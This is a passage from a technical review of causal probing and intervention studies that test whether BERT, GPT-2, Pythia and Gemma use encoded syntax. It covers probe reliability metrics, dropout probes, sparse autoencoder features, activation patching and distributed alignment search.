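This is evidence against the most sceptical interpretation of the nonsense-sentence results, that BERT encodes only words. It is weaker evidence about trees, because the "syntactic" features included the word's position and the sentence's length but no distances between pairs of words. Even if BERT's embeddings contain syntax that isn't reducible to word meaning, a distance probe may still rely on both, and an edit guided by that probe may change both. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational and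 cannot show what the model does with the information.

### Measuring whether an edit stays on target

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) proposes a way to measure both how well an edit works and how much else it disturbs. The method uses one set of probes to guide the edit and a second set, the validation probes, only to check the result. The validation probes are trained on separate data.

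Take "The boy with the keys ____ the door". The target property is the number of the subject, "boy", which determines whether the verb is "locks" or "lock". The property that should stay fixed is the number of "keys". An edit that makes the subject plural is complete if the validation probe now reads the subject as plural with certainty. Let $\hat P$ be the probabilities that the probe gives after the edit and $P^*$ the ideal ones. Completeness is

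$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For edits that remove a property, the ideal is an even split between its $k$ possible values, and multiplying $\delta$ by $k/(k-1)$ keeps the scale from 0 to 1.

Selectivity measures how little the other property changed. With $P$ for the validation probe's reading of "keys" before the edit and $\hat P$ for its reading afterwards,

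$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P, P)}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest change possible from that starting point. Suppose the probe gave "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.5 after it. The distance is 0.3, the largest possible distance is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.625. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2cs/(c+s)$, which comes to 0.74 here. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

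Canby and colleagues applied this to sentences from Wikipedia. They trained the validation probes on a sample in which the two nouns' numbers were statistically independent, so that neither probe could use one noun's number to predict the other's. For the probes that guided the edits, they left the correlation in the training data, since researchers usually have to work with correlated data. The table gives each method's reliability at the model's final layer, at the edit strength that worked best.

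| Method | Type | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | | |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | Gradient counterfactual | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | Gradient counterfactual | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | | |
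| AutoAttack | Gradient counterfactual | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | | |

The best method for every model was a counterfactual one, which replaces a property's value instead of deleting it. But AlterRep, which is also counterfactual, scored below at least one removal method in four of the five models, so counterfactual methods are not more reliable in general. The version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 therefore emphasizes the contrast between linear methods and non-linear methods that follow a probe's gradient. The gradient methods did better at every layer of every model except the last three layers of BERT.

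Tucker and colleagues also followed the gradient of a non-linear probe, so most of these results are encouraging for their method. The main differences are that they edited a whole parse and set no limit on how far the embedding could move, whereas Canby and colleagues capped the change in each of the embedding's numbers. At BERT's final layer, even the capped edits reached only 0.51 to 0.55. But Tucker and colleagues found most of their effects at earlier layers, where gradient edits were more reliable than linear ones, so the final-layer figures may understate how reliable their edits were.

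Gradient edits did much worse in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), which used the same measures and the same collection of sentences with Llama 3 8B and a 70-million-parameter Pythia. FGSM had a reliability of 0.42 in Llama and 0.61 in Pythia. On one set of sentences from a different collection, its completeness in Llama was 0.98 but its selectivity was 0.05, so the edit changed the target but also nearly everything that the second validation probe measured.

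Khorasani and colleagues suspect that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the model's own. Their alternative drops the probe and moves the embedding directly towards a higher score for "are" and a lower one for "is". It was more reliable on the Wikipedia sentences, at 0.87 and 0.89. However, it can't replace a probe for testing whether a model uses syntax, because an edit chosen to make "are" more likely will do so regardless of how the model normally selects verbs.

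#### The trade-off

In every model, stronger edits were more complete but less selective. The strength that affected behaviour most differed from the most reliable one. In the smallest Pythia model, gradient edits damaged verb choice most at strengths above the most reliable one. At those strengths, completeness was nearly perfect, but selectivity was well below its level at lower strengths.

Tucker and colleagues found their largest effects with high dropout and low counterfactual loss, the settings that also change the embedding most. If the same trade-off holds for parses, these effects are the least trustworthy. The fall in question-answering scores when they edited too strongly toward the correct parse is consistent with this. However, nobody has yet measured completeness and selectivity for dropout probes, and doing so would take some care. If a property is present twice, an ordinary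 validation probe might use only the copy that the edit changed, so the edit would appear successful even though the copy that the model uses is still intact. This error would be less likely with a validation probe that uses dropout.

### How dropout could produce a false positive

A probe that uses every syntactic feature the model uses may also use other features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed by detecting a feature that only correlates with its target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the risk is considerable because embeddings have so many dimensions that some will correlate with almost any property by chance. Dropout encourages a probe to use these correlated features because they help when dropout removes a better input.

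A small example shows the size of the problem. Suppose an embedding perfectly records a syntactic property $s$ and contains another property $c$, such as number, that has a correlation of 0.5 with $s$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary linear probe trained to predict $s$ gives $c$ a weight of zero. Dropout adds the same penalty on large weights as before. The table shows the best weights and how far each property moves when an edit raises the probe's output by 1.

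| Dropout rate | Weight on $s$ | Weight on $c$ | Movement of $s$ | Movement of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 1.69 | 0.40 |

Using dropout to avoid a false negative can produce a false positive. Suppose the model uses $c$ and ignores $s$. Edits through the ordinary probe have no effect, as they should, but edits through the dropout probe change the output, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model uses $s$.

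The example also suggests that low dropout rates are safer. A rate of 0.1 is enough to make a probe use both of two identical copies, but it moves the correlate by only 0.07. Raising the rate to 0.4 makes the movement more than five times as large. So an effect that appears at 0.1 is better evidence than one that needs 0.4. For question answering, Tucker and colleagues found effects at 0.1 that grew as the rate rose to 0.4, and correlates could most easily explain the growth. The example is simpler than real probes. If the record of $s$ were noisy, even an ordinary probe would give some weight to $c$.

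Dropout edits also tend to be longer at equal counterfactual loss. In the earlier example with two identical copies, they are about 1.9 times as long. A longer edit can disturb more of the information the upper layers use, including information unrelated to syntax.

### What opposite shifts rule out

The main defence is that edits towards the two parses move the output in opposite directions. Tucker and colleagues compared both edits on the same sentence. If either edit shifts the probability of plural words by $u$ through general damage, and the parse shifts it by $g$ in the direction of the edit, then the edit towards the plural parse produces a shift of $u + g$ and the edit towards the singular parse $u - g$. Subtracting the second shift from the first cancels the damage and leaves $2g$.

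The damage from the two edits may not cancel, because one edit can do more damage than the other. If BERT already favours the singular parse, an edit towards that parse can be short, while an edit towards the plural parse has to be long. Suppose BERT gives plural words a share of 0.3, and damage pulls any prediction towards 0.5. The short edit does little damage and leaves the share near 0.3, while the long one does more and raises it to, say, 0.45. The gap of 0.15 looks like an effect of syntax, even though the model made no use of the parse. If BERT starts out favouring the plural parse, the gap is reversed.

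Damage of this kind cannot push the output below 0.3 for one parse and above it for the other, so comparing the edited outputs with the unedited one is more informative than measuring the gap alone. Tucker and colleagues report that in the 2021 experiments, distance-probe edits moved the masked model's output in both directions on the coordination sentences, making plural words more likely under one parse and singular words more likely under the other. This is hard to explain as damage. The averages in the 2022 study, which compare dropout rates across all layers, use only the gap.

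The unsuccessful edits also give some support to the claim that the interventions change only syntax. Edits through ordinary depth probes used the same procedure on the same sentences but did not consistently shift the masked model's predictions. Gradient descent on an embedding therefore doesn't automatically produce consistent shifts, although the depth edits may also have moved the embeddings a shorter distance.

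#### When a correlate moves too

Even when opposite edits shift BERT's predictions in opposite directions, they may be changing something that varies with the parse, such as the verb's number in the coordination sentences, rather than the parse itself. Treebanks contain many coordinated subjects with plural verbs, so a probe could learn to treat a plural verb after two nouns as a sign that "and" joins them. An edit towards the plural parse might then encode plural number directly in the embedding of the blank. BERT would predict "were" after this edit and "was" after the opposite one, without using the tree. This would still show that BERT uses grammatical number, but not that it uses the structure the experiment was meant to test.

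Grammatical number cannot explain the question-answering results on ambiguous sentences. In "The stranger saw the men and the women were tall", "men" and "women" are both plural, and the verb is "were" under either parse. In the telescope sentences, every noun is singular. In this respect, the question-answering results are stronger evidence than the masked model's, even though the effects were often smaller.

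In those sentences, the edits may change information about word position as well as syntax. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes tend to link words that are close together. If a probe estimates distance in the tree partly from distance in the sentence, an edit that separates "boy" from "telescope" may also make "boy" seem further away in the word order. A model that answered "Who had the telescope?" with the nearest noun before "with" would use no parse, but such an edit could make it switch from "the boy" to "the girl", and the opposite edit could switch it back. There is no direct evidence that this happens in BERT, but the argument from opposite shifts doesn't rule it out.

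### Embeddings that the model would never produce

Tucker and colleagues suspected that some of their strongest edits had pushed embeddings outside the range that the upper layers normally receive. If so, the model's output after those edits may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences. Neither the original probe nor a validation probe can detect this problem, because both were also trained only on ordinary embeddings.

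Tucker and colleagues scored the masked model, BERT, in a way that could hide whether an edit changed more than syntax. BERT spreads its probability over more than 30,000 words, but they kept only a few candidates' probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1. Suppose that before an edit the plural candidates have a total probability of 0.3 and the singular ones 0.5, so the plural share is 0.375. After the edit, the totals are 0.0015 and 0.0005. The plural share has doubled to 0.75, which looks like a strong effect of syntax, but BERT has almost stopped predicting any of these words. Reporting the candidates' total probability before rescaling, both with and without the edit, would show whether this happened.

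This is less of a concern for the question-answering model, because Tucker and colleagues did not rescale its probabilities. They saw no need to, since the model rarely gave more than 1 per cent probability to a starting word outside the two noun phrases. If an intervention had damaged the embedding beyond use, the model would probably have given such words more.

### Controls that would help

Several controls would separate a change of parse from these alternatives. The table shows which of them the main studies ran.

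| Control | Tucker and colleagues, 2021 | Tucker and colleagues, 2022 | Canby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits of equal size | No | No, equal loss instead | In part: a cap on the change in each number |
| Random target trees | No | No | No, they edited number and not trees |
| Sentences with only one correct reading | No | Yes, with the correct parse only | Yes |
| Effect on unrelated information | No | No | Yes, on the number of another noun |

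An experimenter could make the edits the same size by stopping each one once the embedding had moved a set distance. If dropout probes still had larger effects, edit size could not explain the difference. A random edit of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone, as the random directions did in amnesic probing.

Editing towards random trees tests whether the particular parse matters. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell count possible parses with Cayley's formula, which gives $n^{n-2}$ different undirected trees for $n$ words. The ten-word coordination sentence has 100 million, almost all of them absurd. An edit should have little effect on the choice between "was" and "were" if its target tree rearranges other words but keeps "girl" and "dog" the same distance apart. If such an edit had as much effect as one towards the plural parse, the original result would be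 much weaker evidence that the particular parse matters.

When a sentence has only one correct reading, researchers can test whether an edit improves the model's answers. Tucker and colleagues found that answers improved when they edited in the correct parse of sentences like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green". But "keys" and "were" are both plural, so number agreement leads to the same answer as the correct attachment. An edit that strengthened only number agreement might also have improved the answers.

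Using plural nouns in the coordination sentences would distinguish a change in the parse from a direct change in number. In "The man saw the girls and the dogs ____ tall", the right verb is "were" whether both groups are tall or only the dogs are. A model that uses the parse should keep predicting "were" after either edit. If the edit towards the second parse made "was" more likely, it must have changed number directly. Tucker and colleagues used only singular nouns in their coordination sentences for the masked model, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

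Unrelated predictions are just as easy to check. After editing the telescope sentence, the experimenter could ask "Who saw the boy?", to which the answer is "the girl" under both parses. An edit that changed only the syntax would change the answer to "Who had the telescope?" but not the answer to this question. Tucker and colleagues report that an edit takes about a second on a consumer graphics card, so a new set of 243 sentences with two parses each would take about eight minutes per probe.

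## Evidence from left-to-right models and other methods

Most of the evidence so far that syntax mediates predictions comes from BERT and from edits guided by one kind of probe. If those results hold for language models in general, similar ones should appear in left-to-right models and with methods that make different assumptions.

Language models use the syntax they encode to a large extent. In left-to-right models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, changing syntactic information inside the model changes the predicted next word roughly as grammar requires. But most of these experiments change a single feature, such as whether a question word has yet to be linked to its verb. Only one of the studies below edits anything like a parse, and its largest model has about 1.5 billion parameters. There is also much less evidence that models use this information for tasks other than next-word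 prediction.

### Flipping relative clauses in BERT

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tests whether BERT uses what it encodes about the boundaries of relative clauses. The test uses sentences such as "The skater the officers love ____ happy". The blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the right verb is "is", which agrees with "skater". A model that treated the blank as inside the clause would predict "are", which agrees with "officers".

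They started with INLP, the procedure behind amnesic probing. It gave them eight directions in BERT's embeddings, each of which separates words inside relative clauses from words outside. Amnesic probing would delete these directions, but Ravfogel and colleagues flipped them. Let $c_w$ be the embedding's component along direction $w$, and $h^N$ what is left after removing all eight components. Their method, AlterRep, then produces two edited embeddings, which we can write as

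$$h^{+} = h^{N} + \alpha\sum_w |c_w|\,w \qquad\qquad h^{-} = h^{N} - \alpha\sum_w |c_w|\,w$$

All eight classifiers label $h^+$ as inside a relative clause and $h^-$ as outside one, whatever the original embedding encoded. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The main experiments used $\alpha = 4$, so a component of −0.5 becomes 2 in $h^+$ and −2 in $h^-$.

The training sentences made it hard for the classifiers to succeed by recognising words. For example, "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" contains a relative clause, while "My cousin liked the book and hated movies" uses nearly the same words but has no relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, which rarely shows number in English, so the directions were unlikely to encode agreement.

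Ravfogel and colleagues made three predictions about a model that follows English grammar. First, when the two nouns differ in number, editing the model's representation to encode the blank as inside the relative clause should cause more agreement errors, and editing it to encode the blank as outside should cause fewer. Second, neither edit should matter when the nouns match or when there is no relative clause. Third, directions learned from one type of relative clause should work on other types. The table shows the results for the first two predictions in BERT-base, where error is the probability given to the wrong verb ("is" or "are").

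| Sentence | Blank encoded as | Predicted effect on errors | Largest effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skater that the officers love ____ happy. | Inside the clause | More | Up 14 points, at layer 7 |
| The skater that the officers love ____ happy. | Outside the clause | Fewer | Down 2 points, at layer 6 |
| The officers that love the skaters ____ nice. | Either | None | No significant change |
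| The officer ____ nice. | Either | None | No significant change |

The third prediction also held, although the effects were smaller when the directions came from a different type of clause. BERT seems to represent relative clauses partly as a general category and partly by type.

The sentences with matching nouns serve as the control that Tucker and colleagues' coordination experiments lacked. An edit that simply made plural verbs more likely would have changed predictions in those sentences too, and it could not have raised errors for both singular and plural subjects. The result is therefore better evidence about structure than the coordination results.

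As a further control, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the edits with ten random sets of eight directions. Error rates changed very little, and not in the predicted pattern. The random edits used as many directions as the real ones but may have been smaller. AlterRep multiplies the component an embedding already has along a direction, and embeddings may vary less along random directions than along those that mark clauses.

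The effect was moderate. The average error was 8 per cent before any edit, so BERT still favoured the correct verb after an increase of 14 points. The decrease of 2 points was within the margin of error, but there was little room for improvement. When Ravfogel and colleagues looked only at sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the same edit lowered errors by up to 16 points. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because any damage that pulled the two verbs towards equal probability would also have lowered the error in those sentences.

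The effects appeared in the middle layers of BERT-base (layers 5 to 8 of 12) and of BERT-large (layers 12 to 17 of 24), the largest model tested, with about 340 million parameters. Smaller versions with four or eight layers showed the increase in errors at one or two layers, and a two-layer version showed no effect. Yet classifiers could identify relative clauses well at every layer. As with phrase boundaries in amnesic probing, a classifier's success at reading a property at a layer poorly predicted whether an edit there would change the output.

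### Reading a parser's state from GPT-2

A left-to-right model never sees the whole sentence before predicting, so at most it can use an unfinished parse. Eisape and colleagues looked for one in GPT-2. They described unfinished parses with a standard type of parser that keeps a stack, an ordered pile of partial trees waiting to be joined. At each step the parser takes one of three actions:

- GEN puts the next word on top of the stack.
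- LEFT-ARC attaches the second item on the stack to the top one.
- RIGHT-ARC attaches the top item to the one below it.

For "the dog bit the vet", the parser generates "the" and "dog", then uses LEFT-ARC to attach "the" to "dog". It generates "bit" and uses LEFT-ARC again to attach "dog" to "bit" as its subject. It generates and joins "the" and "vet" in the same way, then uses RIGHT-ARC to attach "vet" to "bit" as its object. The sequence of actions up to any word describes the parse so far.

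The main experiments used NP/Z sentences such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of the next clause. The two readings diverge right after "party", where RIGHT-ARC makes it the object of "left", while GEN leaves it unattached so it can become the subject of a verb such as "went".

#### Three probes

Each of the three probe types assumes something different about how GPT-2 might store this state. The geometric probe uses the distances and depths of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. If $\delta$ is the predicted distance between the top two items on the stack, then

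$$P(\text{GEN}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\beta$ sets how sharp it is. With $\tau = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, a distance of 1 gives GEN a probability of 0.12 and a distance of 2 gives it 0.88. If the probe does attach the items, their predicted depths decide which one becomes the head.

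The MLP probe feeds the embeddings of the top two stack items to a small multi-layer network, which chooses an action without using the geometry. The no-stack probe keeps no explicit stack and uses the embeddings of all the words so far and the actions already taken.

The no-stack probe predicted individual actions best, but the MLP probe built more accurate trees. Eisape and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-2's representation of syntax resembles a stack but does not necessarily depend on distances.

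Their first experiment, which used the ordinary structural probe, also suggests how a parse can change while the embeddings of earlier words stay fixed. As GPT-2 reads "Even though the band left the party", the probe links "party" to "left". When "went" arrives, its embedding is closer to that of "party" than the embedding of "left" is, so the spanning tree links "party" to "went" instead.

#### Steering the next words

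To test whether GPT-2 uses the syntax it encodes, Eisape and colleagues used gradient steps to edit its embeddings until a dropout probe assigned more probability to one of the two unfinished parses. They then measured the probability of continuations that fit each reading. They report that the high dropout rate, 0.4, improved the results, but don't say by how much.

Only edits through the MLP probe steered the next words as intended, and they did so at several layers of both the smallest GPT-2 and the largest, GPT-2-XL. Edits through the other two types of probe failed even with dropout. The geometric probe's failure fits the finding that multi-layer distance probes changed BERT's output more than linear ones did. This failure doesn't show that GPT-2 makes no use of distances, for the same reason that ordinary depth probes were misleading in BERT.

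The largest effect was at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, where continuations that treat "party" as a new subject became "~8 fold (3 nats)" more likely. These figures disagree, because an eightfold increase is 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats, and 3 nats is about a twentyfold increase. The 3 is most likely in bits, but the error could also be in the conversion to a ratio.

Eisape and colleagues call the effects "small in absolute terms", which fits either figure. A continuation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is still below 1 in 1,000 after an eightfold increase.

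The edits also had less clear effects on two sets of control continuations, one compatible with both readings and one with neither. The choice of parser may explain part of this. The parser attaches a word to its head only once the word has all its own dependents. In "left the party that was raging", it must use GEN after "party" even if the party is what the band left, so an edit towards GEN doesn't cleanly select one reading.

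Of the studies on left-to-right models, this one is closest to the BERT experiments, and it supports their main conclusion. Eisape and Levy also worked on the BERT study that introduced dropout probes, so this is not a fully independent replication. It also covers only one kind of ambiguity.

### Switching individual features with sparse autoencoders

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, object that Eisape and colleagues' probe assumes a particular parsing procedure that the model is unlikely to follow. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which need neither parsed sentences nor assumptions about parsing.

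A single number in an embedding, or a single unit in a network, often responds to several unrelated things. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a unit in BERT that was active for song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that turns a vector of activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, then rebuilds $x$ from them:

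$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while most features stay at zero. Because only a few features are active at a time, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognise. The autoencoders for Pythia-70m, a left-to-right model with 70 million parameters, have 32,768 features each.

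#### Finding the features that matter

Hanna and Mueller gave the model ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, "the bill" is the object of "signed", and if "was" comes next, it is the subject of a new clause. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the difference in probability between these continuations, kept the most influential features, and labelled them by hand. They found 65 features for NP/Z sentences like these and 155 for a related type, NP/S. In the NP/S opening "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" may be the object of "knew" or the subject of a clause such as "the song was too long".

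Many features in the upper layers were recognisably syntactic. One was active on the subjects of embedded clauses, another on objects, and another on words that could end a subordinate clause. Most of the influential features in the lower layers responded to a single word. One responded only to "the". That word shouldn't favour either reading, but the feature still affected the model's choice. Others had no clear interpretation.

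Hanna and Mueller tested whether the syntactic features controlled the prediction by turning them on or off. In NP/Z sentences, where the model prefers the object reading, they turned subject features on and object features off at the final noun, and moved the end-of-clause features from the noun to the verb. This reversed the model's preference. The opposite changes reversed its preference in NP/S sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. They had found the features using 24 sentences of each type, but the changes also worked on nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

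#### How much of the behaviour the features explain

A set of influential features, together with the links between them, is called a circuit. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the preference for one continuation over the other. Hanna and Mueller measured it with only the circuit active ($C$), with the full model ($M$), and with every feature set to zero ($\varnothing$). A complete circuit scores 1. In Pythia-70m, the NP/S circuit scored 0.20, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference. The NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, so it produces a preference more than three times as strong as the full model's, probably because it lacks features that reduce that preference. Hanna and Mueller found that reaching a score near 1 would take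 many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand.

These scores mean that we can't call the whole procedure syntactic, because most of the features behind the choice remain unlabelled. The scores don't undermine the switching results, which came from the full model with a few features changed.

The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters and the largest in the study, although its circuits were less complete, at 0.07 for NP/S and 0.23 for NP/Z. Its reversal in NP/S sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because neither continuation was likely afterwards. The switch raised the probability of the object continuation from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. A rescaled score would hide this kind of damage.

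Features for both readings were active at the same time in Pythia-70m, and parser-state probes trained on the model also assigned some probability to each. An edit may therefore change the output by strengthening a parse that the model already represents.

### Swapping activations between sentences

Activation patching needs neither a probe nor an autoencoder. The experimenter runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, saves the output of one component from the first run, and inserts it into the second. If the prediction moves towards that of the first sentence, the component carries information that contributes to the difference between the two predictions. The inserted activations come from real sentences, so patching largely avoids creating embeddings the model would never encounter. However, it transfers everything that differs between the two sentences at that point,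 so it isolates syntax well only if the sentences are otherwise closely matched.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used patching to study filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the filler "who" is the object of "liked", so there is a gap after the verb where the object would normally be, and the sentence can end there. If "that" replaces "who", an object such as "her" has to follow the verb. The same dependency appears in questions, relative clauses and several other constructions.

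They tested seven such constructions in three sizes of Pythia and in Google's Gemma 3 1B and 12B. In Pythia 1B, three attention heads (heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9, counting from zero) carried most of the information about the filler to the verb. The same heads mattered in all seven constructions and in twenty sentences from real text, but they did not show the same pattern in control sentences, where the model had to link a capital city to its country over a similar distance. The other models, including Gemma 3 12B, also had a few heads that were shared across constructions.

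Kumon and Yanaka found nothing comparable for negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation, a question or a similar context. A sentence can begin "No students have liked any" but not "The students have liked any". The components that mattered varied across eight such contexts. Kumon and Yanaka suggest they varied because the rule depends on meaning as well as structure. A finding about one part of grammar in these models may therefore not hold for another.

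#### Amplifying the heads

If the three heads help the model with syntax, strengthening them should improve its grammatical judgements. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs. Accuracy on filler-gap patterns rose or stayed the same. Where there was room to improve, it mostly rose steadily as the multiplier increased from 0.8 to 1.5. Accuracy also improved on kinds of gap that they had not used to find the heads.

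Accuracy also rose noticeably in several other categories, including quantifiers, negative polarity items and island effects, which are limits on where a gap can occur. The heads could help with negative polarity items in some contexts without being a mechanism common to all contexts. Subject-verb agreement improved only where a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. These gains are stronger evidence of use than a change in one predicted word, because BLiMP scores depend on the probability of the whole sentence.

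A toy model relies on attention in the same way. Sharma and colleagues trained a two-layer network to choose verbs when distracting nouns came between the subject and the verb. When they blocked the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, or chance, in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the network also routed the information through the first layer, and blocking both links had the same effect.

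#### A head that may not be syntactic

If adjusting an attention head changes a choice that looks syntactic, that does not prove the head handles syntax. In *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, Arnold and Gröbner (2025) studied an ambiguity similar to the one in the telescope sentence, using Gemma 2 2B. In a typical prompt, a carpenter has a saw, a beam has a notch, and the text ends with "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". The model can continue with the instrument, "saw", which attaches the phrase to the verb, or with the attribute, "notch", which attaches it to the noun. Arnold and Gröbner tested 100 prompts and multiplied the output of one head by negative numbers.

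| | Instrument ("saw") | Attribute ("notch") | Another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Head reversed and amplified | 33% | 36% | 31% |

The shift is large, but the head is in the model's first layer, so it has no parse from an earlier layer to use. Its only inputs are the words' initial vectors and positions. In Arnold and Gröbner's printed examples, the instrument is also always mentioned before the attribute, so the head might just tend to copy the noun mentioned first. Reversing the order of the two introductory sentences would test this.

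### Learning which direction to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a trained version of patching. Instead of swapping a component's whole output, it learns one direction $a$ and swaps only the part of the embedding that lies along it:

$$b' = b + \big(s\cdot a - b\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Here $b$ is the embedding from the sentence being edited, $s$ is the matching embedding from its partner, and $a$ has length 1. DAS trains $a$ to make the model produce the partner's next word, whereas a probe is trained on parses without using the model's output. DAS can therefore be expected to find a direction that changes predictions for its training sentences, and testing that direction on new cases is more informative.

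Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran this test on Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained directions on some filler-gap constructions and applied them to others. Their score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which an edit shifts the odds between two words. If "him" is four times as likely as a full stop before the edit, and the full stop is three times as likely as "him" after it, the odds have shifted by a factor of 12 and the score is about 2.5.

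In single-clause sentences, the directions shifted predictions significantly more in constructions left out of training than in either control, at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used the same pairs of next words without a filler-gap dependency, to rule out the possibility that the directions simply made a full stop more likely.

The shared mechanism was less abstract than a grammar rule. Directions transferred better when the fillers were both animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), even within one construction, although the grammar is the same for both. They also transferred poorly from sentences with one clause to sentences with two.

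#### Does the method overfit?

Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS on Pythia 1B and tested it with new sentence templates and a completely different vocabulary. DAS failed to generalise, while activation patching gave consistent results. They conclude that DAS had probably learned features of the training sentences instead of the dependency, and that earlier studies had not checked for this carefully enough.

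The comparison somewhat favors patching, which takes fresh activations from every test pair and so has nothing to overfit. DAS tests the stronger claim that one direction carries the information in every sentence. It may have failed because 200 training sentences were too few to find such a direction, or because the model stores the information differently for different words. The effect of animacy is some evidence for the second explanation. Kumon and Yanaka got similar results when they varied the learning rate and the length of training, but training on a much larger and more varied set of sentences would help to decide between the two explanations.

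Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues partly answer the criticism in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They trained directions in one language and applied them in others, testing fifteen languages and four models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. The directions for number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies transferred significantly better than controls, including between some languages with different scripts. Transfer was strongest between languages with similar grammar.

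They also added a check, modelled on Kumon and Yanaka's, in which the model had to predict different words after the same sentence openings. For number agreement and filler-gap dependencies, the directions still mostly outperformed the controls. This test is easier than changing the whole vocabulary because the openings stay the same. The sentences in different languages were also close translations, so a direction could partly track word meanings that the languages share, though this would not easily explain why grammatical similarity matters.

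Two other studies found transfer within English. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied DAS to a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age twelve. Directions learned from questions scored 10.6 on new questions and 6.2 on sentences that front the object, like "The author, the teacher liked". Directions learned from the fronted sentences scored 7.8 on questions. Scores above 8, which they count as strong, appeared only after about 50 million tokens of training. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) applied DAS to questions about part of a coordination, such as "What did she go to the shop and buy?" Some of these questions sound more acceptable than others, and directions learned from clear cases also captured how models treated new, intermediate ones.

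Edits to a parse might instead change how the model represents word order. None of these tests directly addresses that concern, but *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does. It found that the effects of interventions in GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI whose smaller version has about 20 billion parameters, depended at least partly on sentence structure and not on linear order alone. This pattern was nearly perfect in some conditions and much weaker in others.

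### Whether one task's features serve another

Almost all of these experiments measured next-word predictions. Hanna and Mueller also tested whether the features that control those predictions help a model answer questions about the same sentence. For example, they followed "The boy fed the chicken smiled" with a question about whether the boy fed the chicken. The right answer is no, because the sentence means that someone fed chicken to the boy.

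Pythia-70m could not do the task, but Gemma 2 2B correctly answered 83 per cent of questions about NP/S sentences and 71 per cent of those about NP/Z sentences. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50 per cent. Hanna and Mueller compared the features that most influenced Gemma's answers with those that had influenced its next-word predictions. Of all the features in either set, 0 per cent were in both for NP/S sentences and 0.2 per cent for NP/Z sentences.

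The low overlap alone would be weak evidence, because the next-word circuits captured so little of Gemma's behaviour that the undiscovered parts could overlap a great deal. But Hanna and Mueller also switched the subject and object features while Gemma answered the questions, and its accuracy barely changed, even though the same kind of switch had reversed its preferred next word. Many of the features that influenced the answers had little to do with the sentence. Some promoted "Yes" and were normally active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

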